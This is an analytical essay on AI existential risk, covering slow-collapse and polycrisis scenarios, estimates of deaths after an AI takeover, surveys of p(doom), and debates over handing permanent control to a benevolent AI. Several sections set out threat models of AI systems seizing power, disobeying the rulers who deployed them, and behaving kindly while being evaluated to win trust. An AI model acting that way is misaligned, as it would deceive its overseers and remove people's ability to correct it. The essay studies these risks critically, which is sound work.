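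Kasirzadeh's example, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes its name from the initials of several risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and fake evidence is so common that public debate has almost broken down. Elsewhere Kasirzadeh describes how surveillance could escalate, as citizens resist it and governments respond by watching them more closely. A country might cope with any one of these problems, but together they could make it collapse after a shock that it would once have survived.

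Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario needs a trigger and ends in collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, since people could lose their influence while the economy grows and public services run normally. A dictatorship can fit either of Kasirzadeh's categories, decisive or accumulative, because a ruler may take power in a coup or spend twenty years weakening the courts.

Surveillance also has opposite effects in two of these arguments. It makes a regime harder to overthrow in the argument for permanent dictatorship, while in Kasirzadeh's scenario it destroys trust and helps make society fragile. Both effects are possible, but a government close to collapse is unlikely to become a permanent dictatorship.

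### The polycrisis model

Bales offers a way to reconcile them. AI could first weaken a state, and the disorder could then give someone the chance to take over and build a much stronger one. This possibility belongs to what he calls a polycrisis, in which several crises make one another worse. His threat model makes three claims:

1. **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and a concentration of wealth.
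2. **Interaction:** Together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. **Catastrophe:** The combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one.

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of damage by itself, and an epidemic would do 20. If the epidemic arrived while the hospitals' computers were down, the two together might do 100.

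Bales argues that harms from AI would often combine in this way because they would weaken society's general ability to deal with problems. Rising inequality could cause unrest and leave the state less able to act. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people with private doctors and gated houses might not notice how bad things had become, although they would have the most power to help. Disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong.

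The crisis could then lead to catastrophe in three ways. Power could become extremely concentrated, because a few people control the best AI and nobody else is organised enough to stop them. People could hand over so many decisions that AI systems run society with no human in control. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society that had already given them weapons and authority. An AI system would then need less capability to succeed, and less determination to try because the attempt would be less risky.

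Bales begins with fairly cautious assumptions. No country or company dominates the world at first, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has an insatiable goal. The model therefore shows how all three outcomes might arise from a world quite like today's. It is much less informative about how likely they are, because Bales deliberately leaves out most of the ways things could go well. He acknowledges, for example, that a dramatic accident could lead governments to regulate AI carefully, which would reduce other harms too. The second claim is plausible for a society whose institutions are already failing, but less so for one that learns from its first few disasters.

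### When AI takes over and people survive

The boundary of "extinction" is itself unclear. Sienicki and Sienicki use the word only if every living human has disappeared. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, include scenarios in which AI leads to the death of "almost all" humans. Their taxonomy would therefore cover a catastrophe that left only ten thousand people alive on remote islands. Sienicki and Sienicki would classify the same outcome as a collapse if the survivors could never recover.

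An AI takeover could also leave billions alive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how many in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI seized nearly all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That gives an expected death toll of about half of humanity:

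0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Most of the risk of extinction in this estimate comes from industry. AI systems that did not care about people might build so many factories and power plants that they boiled the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach in space by well under a billionth. A very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough for them to spare people. He estimates about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to do so, either because it cared a little about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it met later, would reward it for sparing them.

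A commenter on the essay put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the likely result of a takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and no experiment can currently settle the disagreement. Still, his argument is a good reason not to assume that people would die if they lost control to AI. People who survived a takeover would be permanently disempowered. AI systems that cared slightly about people might still destroy most of the natural world and keep humans in a shelter.

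### How a gradual loss could end in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction, even if AI systems never become power-seeking. People need a lot of land, water and energy to live well. If they lost influence globally and permanently, they could not stop the economy from using these resources for something else.

Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land. Suppose AI-run companies want much of it for solar panels and data centres and can outbid farmers. Food prices rise, and people whose work nobody needs can't afford to eat. Governments that get their revenue from those companies choose not to intervene. The result might look like a famine or a series of famines, and it could happen without any AI system aiming to kill anyone.

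Several things would have to be true for this to kill everyone:

- Machines would have to be able to maintain and expand the economy without any human help. Otherwise the companies would need to keep at least some workers alive.
- The economy would have to keep growing until it used up or poisoned things that all people need. Taking half the farmland would be a horrifying disaster, but billions might survive it.
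- People would have to be unable to buy, vote for or forcibly defend even a small reserve of land.
- The process would have to reach every group, including those that grow their own food far from any data centre.
- Nobody with power, human or AI, could be willing and able to pay for their survival.

The last condition is the hardest to meet if Greenblatt is right that keeping people alive would take few resources. But he makes an exception for AI systems in an industrial race that cannot coordinate. If one of them spent a substantial share of its resources on keeping people alive, it could fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which anyone who puts people first is at a competitive disadvantage. Their argument for extinction therefore holds only if competition stays fierce even after AI systems have become far more capable than people. If the competitors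 could agree to leave people one continent, humanity would survive but have very little influence.

In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers who developed the gradual disempowerment argument expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless people change course. The researcher writes that humanity could then go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually, and that this "could be more likely than not".

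### When a dictator loses control

A dictatorship can also turn into an AI takeover if the AI systems that replaced the army and secret police stop obeying the ruler. By then, the ruler will have spent years making sure that nobody else can resist.

If AI systems replaced a human ruler, ordinary citizens might not notice for some time, because the same drones would still patrol the streets. But the change would affect how long the regime lasted and whether its subjects survived. A human ruler probably wants subjects, while the AI systems might have no use for them.

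Because of these overlaps, adding up the estimates for each category overstates the total risk. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI-enabled world dictatorship and a 10% chance of an AI takeover, the total is 15% only if the two can't both happen. If there is a 3% chance that both happen, with a dictatorship forming first and then losing control to AI, the chance of at least one is 12%.

### Surveys that combine the outcomes

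People who work on AI often summarise their views as p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some people mean literal extinction by "doom", and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore have different outcomes in mind.

The most widely quoted survey also combines extinction and disempowerment in a single question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw at most one of three versions of the question.

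| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These figures combine the chance of extinction with the chance of severe disempowerment without extinction. A researcher who gave extinction a 9% chance and disempowerment without extinction a 1% chance would answer 10%, and so would one who believed the reverse, so nobody can separate the two using the published answers. The paper presents the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which makes it easier to mistake them for the odds of extinction alone. It is also unclear whether a world dictatorship would count as disempowerment, since some people would say that "the human species" keeps its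 power as long as one human rules.

The wording seems to have affected the answers in another way. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the median answer to the second version should have been no higher than the median for the first. Instead it was twice as high, and AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports criticism of the question's framing. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of a permanent disaster seriously, but poor evidence of its exact probability.

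In a separate AI Impacts question, 73% of the researchers who answered thought that "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations" deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The share was 71% for AI making economic inequality worse and 86% for the spread of false information. The paper notes that a researcher might be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. The question also covered ordinary repression, so the 73% cannot be compared with the 5% and 10% medians.

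Researchers still ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Like the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, the models gave a single probability for both outcomes. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. This agreement is not strong evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same writing.

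### Estimates that separate them

A few forecasters have tried to distinguish extinction from other outcomes. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert predicted a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of short-term predictions) gave 9% and 1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a forecast of about 3% for extinction caused by AI this century, from a tournament run by the organisation behind the 2022 one. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe by the number of deaths, so a dictatorship that killed few people would not have counted, however long it lasted.

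In *AI Reference Classes*, the economist Freitas Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with earlier events that might resemble its arrival. Depending on the comparison, the average estimate of the chance of extinction ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. The expected share of human resources that AI would come to control was about 16–26%. Freitas Groff calls the exercise non-academic, and these estimates are rough starting points, but they suggest that AI could gain a lot of control in many futures in which people survive.

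More recent forecasts of extinction are similar to the tournament's. In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Ord's estimate of about one in six is not directly comparable, because it covers existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. The same paper misreports it as the probability of human extinction by 2100.

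Greenblatt's estimate shows how far the chance of an AI takeover could exceed the chance of extinction. If there were a 10% chance of a takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover caused extinction, the chance of extinction by this route would be 2.5%, and the chance that people survived under AI systems they could not remove would be 7.5%.

Other surveys include direct questions about dystopia. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had separate questions on the collapse of civilisation and on a future in which advanced AI overtakes the world's governments and rules in a way most people find unacceptable, for example with constant surveillance and no privacy. The second question is clearer than the one AI Impacts asked, but it concerns rule by AI instead of by a human dictator, and it doesn't address whether that rule would be permanent.

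In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, superforecasters and the public about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and, separately, about democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. Because the questions were separate, readers can tell whether someone fears mass death, political decline or both. Backsliding is much less severe than permanent dictatorship, because a country can recover its democracy, as Spain and Chile did in the twentieth century.

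Forecasters disagree even when questions are carefully worded. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts discussed their disagreements about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When experts are this far apart, an average mostly reflects how many people from each side took part. The forecasts are more useful for showing which outcomes people have in mind than for deciding whether the risk is 3% or 10%.

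### Whether slow scenarios are too vague to test

Jedlička objects that slow scenarios leave out too much detail about how societies work. In Jedlička's view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. extend current trends into the future and assume that people's attitudes will stay much the same. Jedlička argues that they use sociology, economics and history only superficially, and so miss many points where events could change direction. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

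A vague scenario can also fit almost any evidence. Someone who expects people to lose economic power could interpret falling wages as the loss itself and rising wages as the comfortable period before it. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds beyond which society becomes fragile, but the paper does not specify them. Without them, twenty years of minor AI disasters could mean either that collapse is close or that society copes well with such disasters.

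Fast scenarios are often vague too. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that people usually discuss extinction from AI in abstract terms, with few concrete steps from today's systems to the disaster. Chin instead maps each risk as a chain from a hazard to an event to its consequences. The paper treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It also classifies each risk by whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI system or many are involved, and whether the causes are linear or include feedback loops. A chain with feedback is harder to test because the same event can be both a cause and an effect.

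Applying this method to the state would turn the gradual argument into predictions. Governments that come to depend on taxes from AI companies should spend less on people who don't work than similar governments that depend on taxes from wages. Strikes in automated industries should win fewer concessions. Officials should overrule AI systems less often over time, even when the systems make as many mistakes as before. If several countries got most of their revenue from AI for decades and their unemployed citizens kept both generous services and real political influence, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

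Slow scenarios are in one respect easier to test than a sudden takeover, because their early stages should happen in public and in many countries at different times. The final stage is harder to test, because no early observation can show that a loss of human influence, or a dictatorship, will last forever.

If people acted on a warning about AI in time, historians might be unable to tell decades later whether the warning had been wrong or had prevented the harm.

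## Whether survival without control is as bad as extinction

Extinction and a permanent dystopia both count as existential catastrophes if they destroy most of humanity's potential, but that doesn't make them equally bad. 80,000 Hours goes further and calls permanent totalitarianism "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", because a huge population would be trapped under a cruel regime that would almost certainly never end.

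The claim depends on three premises, and people seldom state the last one.

1. Extinction is so bad mainly because it destroys humanity's potential.
2. A permanent dystopia would destroy most of that potential too.
3. No other difference between the two matters much.

### Lost potential as a measure

Extinction would kill eight billion people, which would be terrible even if humanity had no future to lose. The first premise is that these deaths matter less than the loss of everyone who could have lived later. Anyone who gives no weight to people who may never exist will reject this premise.

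Losing most of the future's value is very different from losing all of it. Suppose a dystopia keeps 5% of the value of a future with 10¹⁶ good lives, Bostrom's figure for how many are still possible on Earth. That 5% is worth as much as 5 × 10¹⁴ good lives, more than 4,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. The dystopia would be a catastrophe compared with what people could have had, but it would still be far better than extinction.

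### The chance of recovery

Survivors of a dystopia might one day escape it, which nobody can do after extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, survival is better whenever

D + q × G > 0

Here D is the value of people's lives under the dystopia, which is negative if those lives are bad enough. G is the value of the good future that would follow a recovery, and q is the chance of recovering. If G is 100 and D is −4, any chance of recovery above 4% makes survival better than extinction.

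If the dystopia is permanent, q is zero and the comparison depends only on D, which reflects what life under the regime is like, so the third premise is false.

The formula also assumes that happiness in the distant future can make up for earlier misery. Someone who spends her life in a labour camp gains nothing from the happiness of strangers born 5,000 years later. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism for this reason, arguing that it treats separate people as if they were one.

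### Which people count

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare across everyone who ever lives, so a happy life that never begins is a loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born cannot be made worse off.

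Many people who find the second idea plausible still think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. They may accept an asymmetry in which possible lives count if they would be bad but not if they would be good.

The table compares these views using invented numbers. It assumes one generation alive now and, unless humanity dies out, 1,000 later generations of the same size. A welfare score of zero means a life is neither better nor worse for the person than no life at all.

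| Future | Living people | Each later generation | Total view | Living people only | Asymmetry |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Freedom and prosperity | 10 | 10 | 10,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Comfort without control | 8 | 8 | 8,008 | 8 | 8 |
| Dictatorship, with lives barely worth living | 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |
| No more births, but everyone alive lives well | 9 | None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sudden, painless extinction | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
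| Comfort now, misery for descendants | 9 | −2 | −1,991 | 9 | −1,991 |
| Cruel dictatorship | −5 | −5 | −5,005 | −5 | −5,005 |

On the total view, the dictatorship with lives barely worth living loses 90% of the free future's value but is still far better than either kind of extinction. If only living people count, it is much worse than a world where people stop having children. The future in which descendants suffer shifts even more in rank, from tying for second place if only living people count to being worse than extinction on the other two views. A gradual loss of power could follow this pattern if people lived well on AI's output for decades before losing access to it.

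Some person-affecting views also count people who will be born later, but these face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A world dictatorship would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations it would rule people who would never have existed without it. If one of them has a life worth living, the original takeover hasn't made her worse off. The regime still harms her if it jails her for telling a joke. On such a view, a permanent dictatorship is bad mainly because of what it does to each generation, and humanity's lost potential matters much less.

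Comfort without control loses only 20% of the free future's value on the total view. By Greaves's formula, that would not be an existential catastrophe even at the 50% threshold. But the table uses the same population for both futures. If free people would have settled other planets and become a hundred times more numerous, but an AI kept them comfortably on Earth, the loss would be over 99%. Someone who holds the total view could therefore consider a pleasant but confined future a catastrophe, even if nobody living in it had any complaint.

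### When survival would be worse than extinction

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, as 80,000 Hours points out. No regime could keep this up forever, because killing at that rate would, ignoring births, reduce eight million people to about 6,000 within a century. A permanent dictatorship would have to be less deadly, though it could still keep people alive in misery.

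Life under past dictatorships varied widely. East Germans in the 1980s lived under Stasi surveillance, but most of them also had jobs, friends and children, and few would have been better off if they had never been born. That is much harder to say of someone born in a North Korean prison camp. People in such camps usually struggle to survive, which suggests that they value their lives, but they may also do so because they fear death or hope for release, and under a permanent regime that hope would be false.

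Researchers use the term "s-risk" for the risk of far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. A ruler might cause such suffering deliberately, out of hatred or revenge, or it might be a by-product of how an economy works. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that a state could deny protection to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and use them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. If they can, a state could run so many copies that their suffering would outweigh the combined happiness of all its human citizens.

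People who agree on how much suffering a world contains may still disagree about whether it is better than an empty one, because they weigh suffering against happiness differently and no experiment could determine the right weight. Suppose 99% of a population have lives worth +10 and 1% have lives of torment worth −500. The average is +4.9, so on the total view this world is better than an empty one. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the average becomes −5.1 and the empty world is better.

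### Developers who expect a benevolent AI ruler

The claim that survival without control is as bad as extinction is hardest to defend when nobody suffers, for example if a kind and competent AI that nobody can ever remove gives everyone a good life.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule everyone permanently. This was not his preferred outcome, but he considered it much better than everyone dying, and he believed nobody could now stop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

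This is one writer's report of conversations, so it can't show how common the view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, credits Teslo with an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Both writers oppose the idea.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) offers some support for Teslo's account. Unnamed sources told Mills that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI called this "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so Ball is not a neutral source.

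Leaders of the main companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, have publicly rejected the idea. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Mills notes that Amodei has also said people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but will want to stay in charge in many other cases even if they make worse decisions. These positions are compatible, because a hospital that lets AI choose treatments can still switch the AI off.

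Teslo also describes a smaller group who would accept human extinction if something better took humanity's place. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe concerns the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI, so the outcome they accept might not qualify. Whether an AI civilisation would fulfil that potential depends partly on whether its members were conscious, because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy it.

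### The argument that little would be lost

The case for a benevolent AI ruler starts from the idea that what matters is how well people's lives go. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that medicine can prevent or treat. Human governments also start wars and neglect problems that take longer than one term of office to solve. If an AI could do much better, keeping humans in charge would lead to avoidable deaths every year. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

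Mills reports that supporters of handing control to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. But regulators can recall a faulty car and compare its accidents with those of millions of human drivers. The comparison supports letting AI make many decisions, but gives little support to making the arrangement irreversible.

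Supporters of rule by a kind AI can argue that most people have little to lose, because they have very little influence over civilisation today. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had on average a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. A factory worker in North Korea has no vote that matters, and a kind AI would replace a cruel ruler who already ignores her.

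This is a good argument that most people would hardly notice the loss of their own influence, but people also benefit from shared influence. Voters together can remove a government, and ministers who know this treat each of them better. People without influence can also gain it. Women in Britain could not vote for Parliament in 1850, but they could campaign, and by 1928 they could vote on the same terms as men. Under a ruler that nobody could remove, the North Korean worker would be much better off, but she and her grandchildren would lose the chance to govern themselves one day.

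The ruler might also find it hard to give people good lives if a good life includes doing things that matter. Teslo has found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI did all the work. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the essayist Jack Despain Zhou describes a friend who used Claude to set a world record for the fastest software-assisted completion of the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never attempted the game before, and setting the record took a couple of days of prompting. Someone who had spent years on that record might reasonably feel that it now meant less.

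People still play chess almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, and raising a child doesn't become pointless because an AI could do it better. But if people strongly want to govern themselves, being unable to do so makes them worse off on any view that counts getting what one wants as part of welfare. Whoever rules them could remove that frustration by changing what they want, but many people would consider that worse than leaving them frustrated.

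### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that an AI's kindness would not solve the main problem, which is that people would have no control over its power. Sparrow builds on Pettit's view that even a kind ruler dominates people who lack such control, just as an owner who lets a pet run around the house still controls the pet.

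Sparrow argues that even an AI that interfered only for people's own good would leave them unfree, as a benevolent dictator would. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge decisions and resist them if the challenge fails.

The AI might instead act like a civil servant, asking people what they want and finding the best way to provide it. Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful in this role, but points out that citizens can overthrow a government that fails to convince them, not just advise it. A superintelligent AI could defeat any such attempt, so it would follow people's wishes only as long as it chose to.

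Sparrow argues that people would be unfree if a superintelligent AI could harm them at will, even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to. Their freedom would be safe only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent could also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

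Sparrow expects domination to affect how people behave. Citizens pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living at an AI's mercy would try to guess what it wanted and avoid annoying it, as employees do with an unpredictable boss. This prediction is less convincing for a reliably kind AI, since people might stop worrying after a few decades. They would still be under its power, but the objection would then be only to their status, not to anything they felt.

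Luck agrees that a friendly AI would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. In his example, technology makes humanity decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that can never act against human interests lets them do it, while one that can overrule people stops them. The second AI dominates humanity, but the future with it is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, since parents need some unchecked power over their children to care for them.

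Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children. Children also grow up, and courts can remove them from cruel parents, but nobody could remove humanity from a cruel AI. The alien example shows that it can be good for something to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that the same system should have permanent power over everything else. A court, for example, can strike down laws without running the schools. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

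Sparrow's argument shows that life under a kind AI would lack something important, but not that it would be as bad as extinction. Billions of people have lived under kings they could not remove, and many had lives well worth living. For the AI's rule to be as bad as extinction, freedom from domination would have to matter more than everything good in the lives of everyone who would ever live.

### Correcting moral mistakes

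Self-government may also be valuable because it lets people find out that they were wrong. In 1700 most European governments accepted slavery. If they had built an immortal, perfectly obedient ruler to uphold their values, it might still be protecting slave traders today. Governments abolished slavery partly because enslaved people rebelled and campaigners changed public opinion, and a ruler that nobody could remove could ignore both.

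An AI that could improve its own moral views would be less likely to have this problem. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, supports handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophical questions, because they would be more likely than humans to find the right answers and less likely to make terrible moral errors. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* observes that people find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. Machines with better morals might stop people from favouring their own group, and losing the freedom to behave badly is not always bad.

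Forethought's essay also responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans. It argues that the present course could disenfranchise far more beings, because people may create huge numbers of digital minds and give them no rights. Among other things, it proposes giving AI systems basic political rights. This could be fair if they have interests of their own, but it might still end human control. If 800 billion AI systems voted alongside eight billion people, humans would have about 1% of the votes.

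The main difficulty is checking whether an AI's moral views are better than people's or merely different. If an AI said that a common practice was gravely wrong, people might be unable to tell whether it was right. Reformers have always faced the same doubt, but a society that adopted their ideas could abandon them if they turned out badly, as the United States did with Prohibition.

People could use the AI as an adviser for a century before deciding whether to give it permanent power. A century is about one ten-millionth of the next billion years, so the wait would be worthwhile to someone who cares about that whole period if it reduced the chance of a permanent mistake by more than that fraction. It would be far too long for someone who cares only about people alive now, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. Counting future people therefore makes extinction look worse, but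 it is also a strong reason not to rush into an irreversible handover to avoid today's problems.

The case for waiting assumes that people could stay safely in charge for a century. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *Being Against Handoverism*. He thinks the proposed alternatives to a handover would either be worse or soon fail, and the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak has proposed keeping humans in control by using well-aligned AI to watch over other AI, but Mowshowitz thinks this would require a limit on the speed of progress that nobody knows how to impose.

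### Disagreements about values and about facts

Sparrow and Luck both accept that a friendly AI would dominate people. They disagree about whether domination is always worth avoiding, which is a question of values, so they would probably still disagree if they knew exactly what the AI would do. Whether possible people count and how much happiness could make up for someone else's torment are also questions of values.

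Teslo and the developer may not disagree much about values. The developer didn't want an AI to rule humanity, but he believed that superintelligence was coming and that the only alternative to AI rule was death. If governments could stop or slow its development, he might well prefer that. Whether they can is a factual question about politics and technology, and so is whether the other plans would fail, as Mowshowitz claims.

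Some disputes involve both facts and values. Whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction depends on the facts of how its subjects would live and on when a life is worth living, which is mostly a matter of values. Whether AI systems can suffer is a factual question, though nobody knows how to test it.

Alexander supports a benevolent AI ruler only if people have first established to their satisfaction that it is fully aligned. This is another factual condition, and probably the hardest to meet. An AI seeking power for other reasons could behave kindly while people decided whether to trust it, so a long record of good behaviour would not be enough. Researchers would need a way to examine its goals directly, and a mistake would be permanent.

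## Safeguards and how they conflict

A safeguard against one catastrophe can make another more likely. The conflict is sharpest over surveillance. Watching everyone might stop a small group from killing millions of people, but it could also help a dictator stay in power forever.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mostly through luck.

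Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would soon work it out. They could ban glass and search people's homes, but Bostrom expects many cities would still burn.

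The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. **Limited global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
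3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If an invention let ten million people each destroy a city and only one in a million wanted to, ten cities would be lost. The threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die, so the police would have to stop each attacker beforehand. Since they would not know whom to watch, they would have to watch everyone. Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would take real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases in place before the invention exists. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious.

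Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says his argument does not settle whether more surveillance or world government would be good, and warns that a system capable of supporting totalitarian rule is a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. Narrower measures could give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

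The case for surveillance is also weaker than it first appears because Bostrom defines devastation broadly. His definition includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, and humanity would probably recover from many such disasters. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%, and one devastation in ten would permanently ruin humanity's future. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk from devastation by 0.8 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, it would increase existential risk overall. It would still save about 96 million lives on average, so someone who cared mainly about people alive today might support it.

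### Thiel's objection

The investor Peter Thiel worries more that frightened people might accept too much government power. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said that the usual answer to nuclear weapons, AI and other existential risks is world government, which could become a totalitarian state. Thiel puts this in Christian terms and suggests that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon, but the argument does not depend on his religion. People who fear extinction may give up freedoms they would otherwise defend, and a government can use a danger that never goes away as a permanent excuse to keep its emergency powers.

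One precedent is the Reichstag fire of 1933, after which Hitler's government used fear of a communist uprising to suspend civil liberties. Germans did not regain them until the regime fell. But fear of nuclear war has not produced a world government. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Douthat pointed out that a tyrant of this kind might use tools Thiel has helped build. Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to find people. He answered that he did not think he was building tools for such a tyrant.

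Thiel's objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who proposes world government to prevent a catastrophe, but it does not make the catastrophe less likely. If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, a world that rejected all controls on technology would eventually face devastation. Both dangers would be smaller if governments could control dangerous technology without watching everyone.

### Monitoring chips instead of people

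Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material and the places that handle it, without having to follow every physicist. The system has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But the system has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without a world police force.

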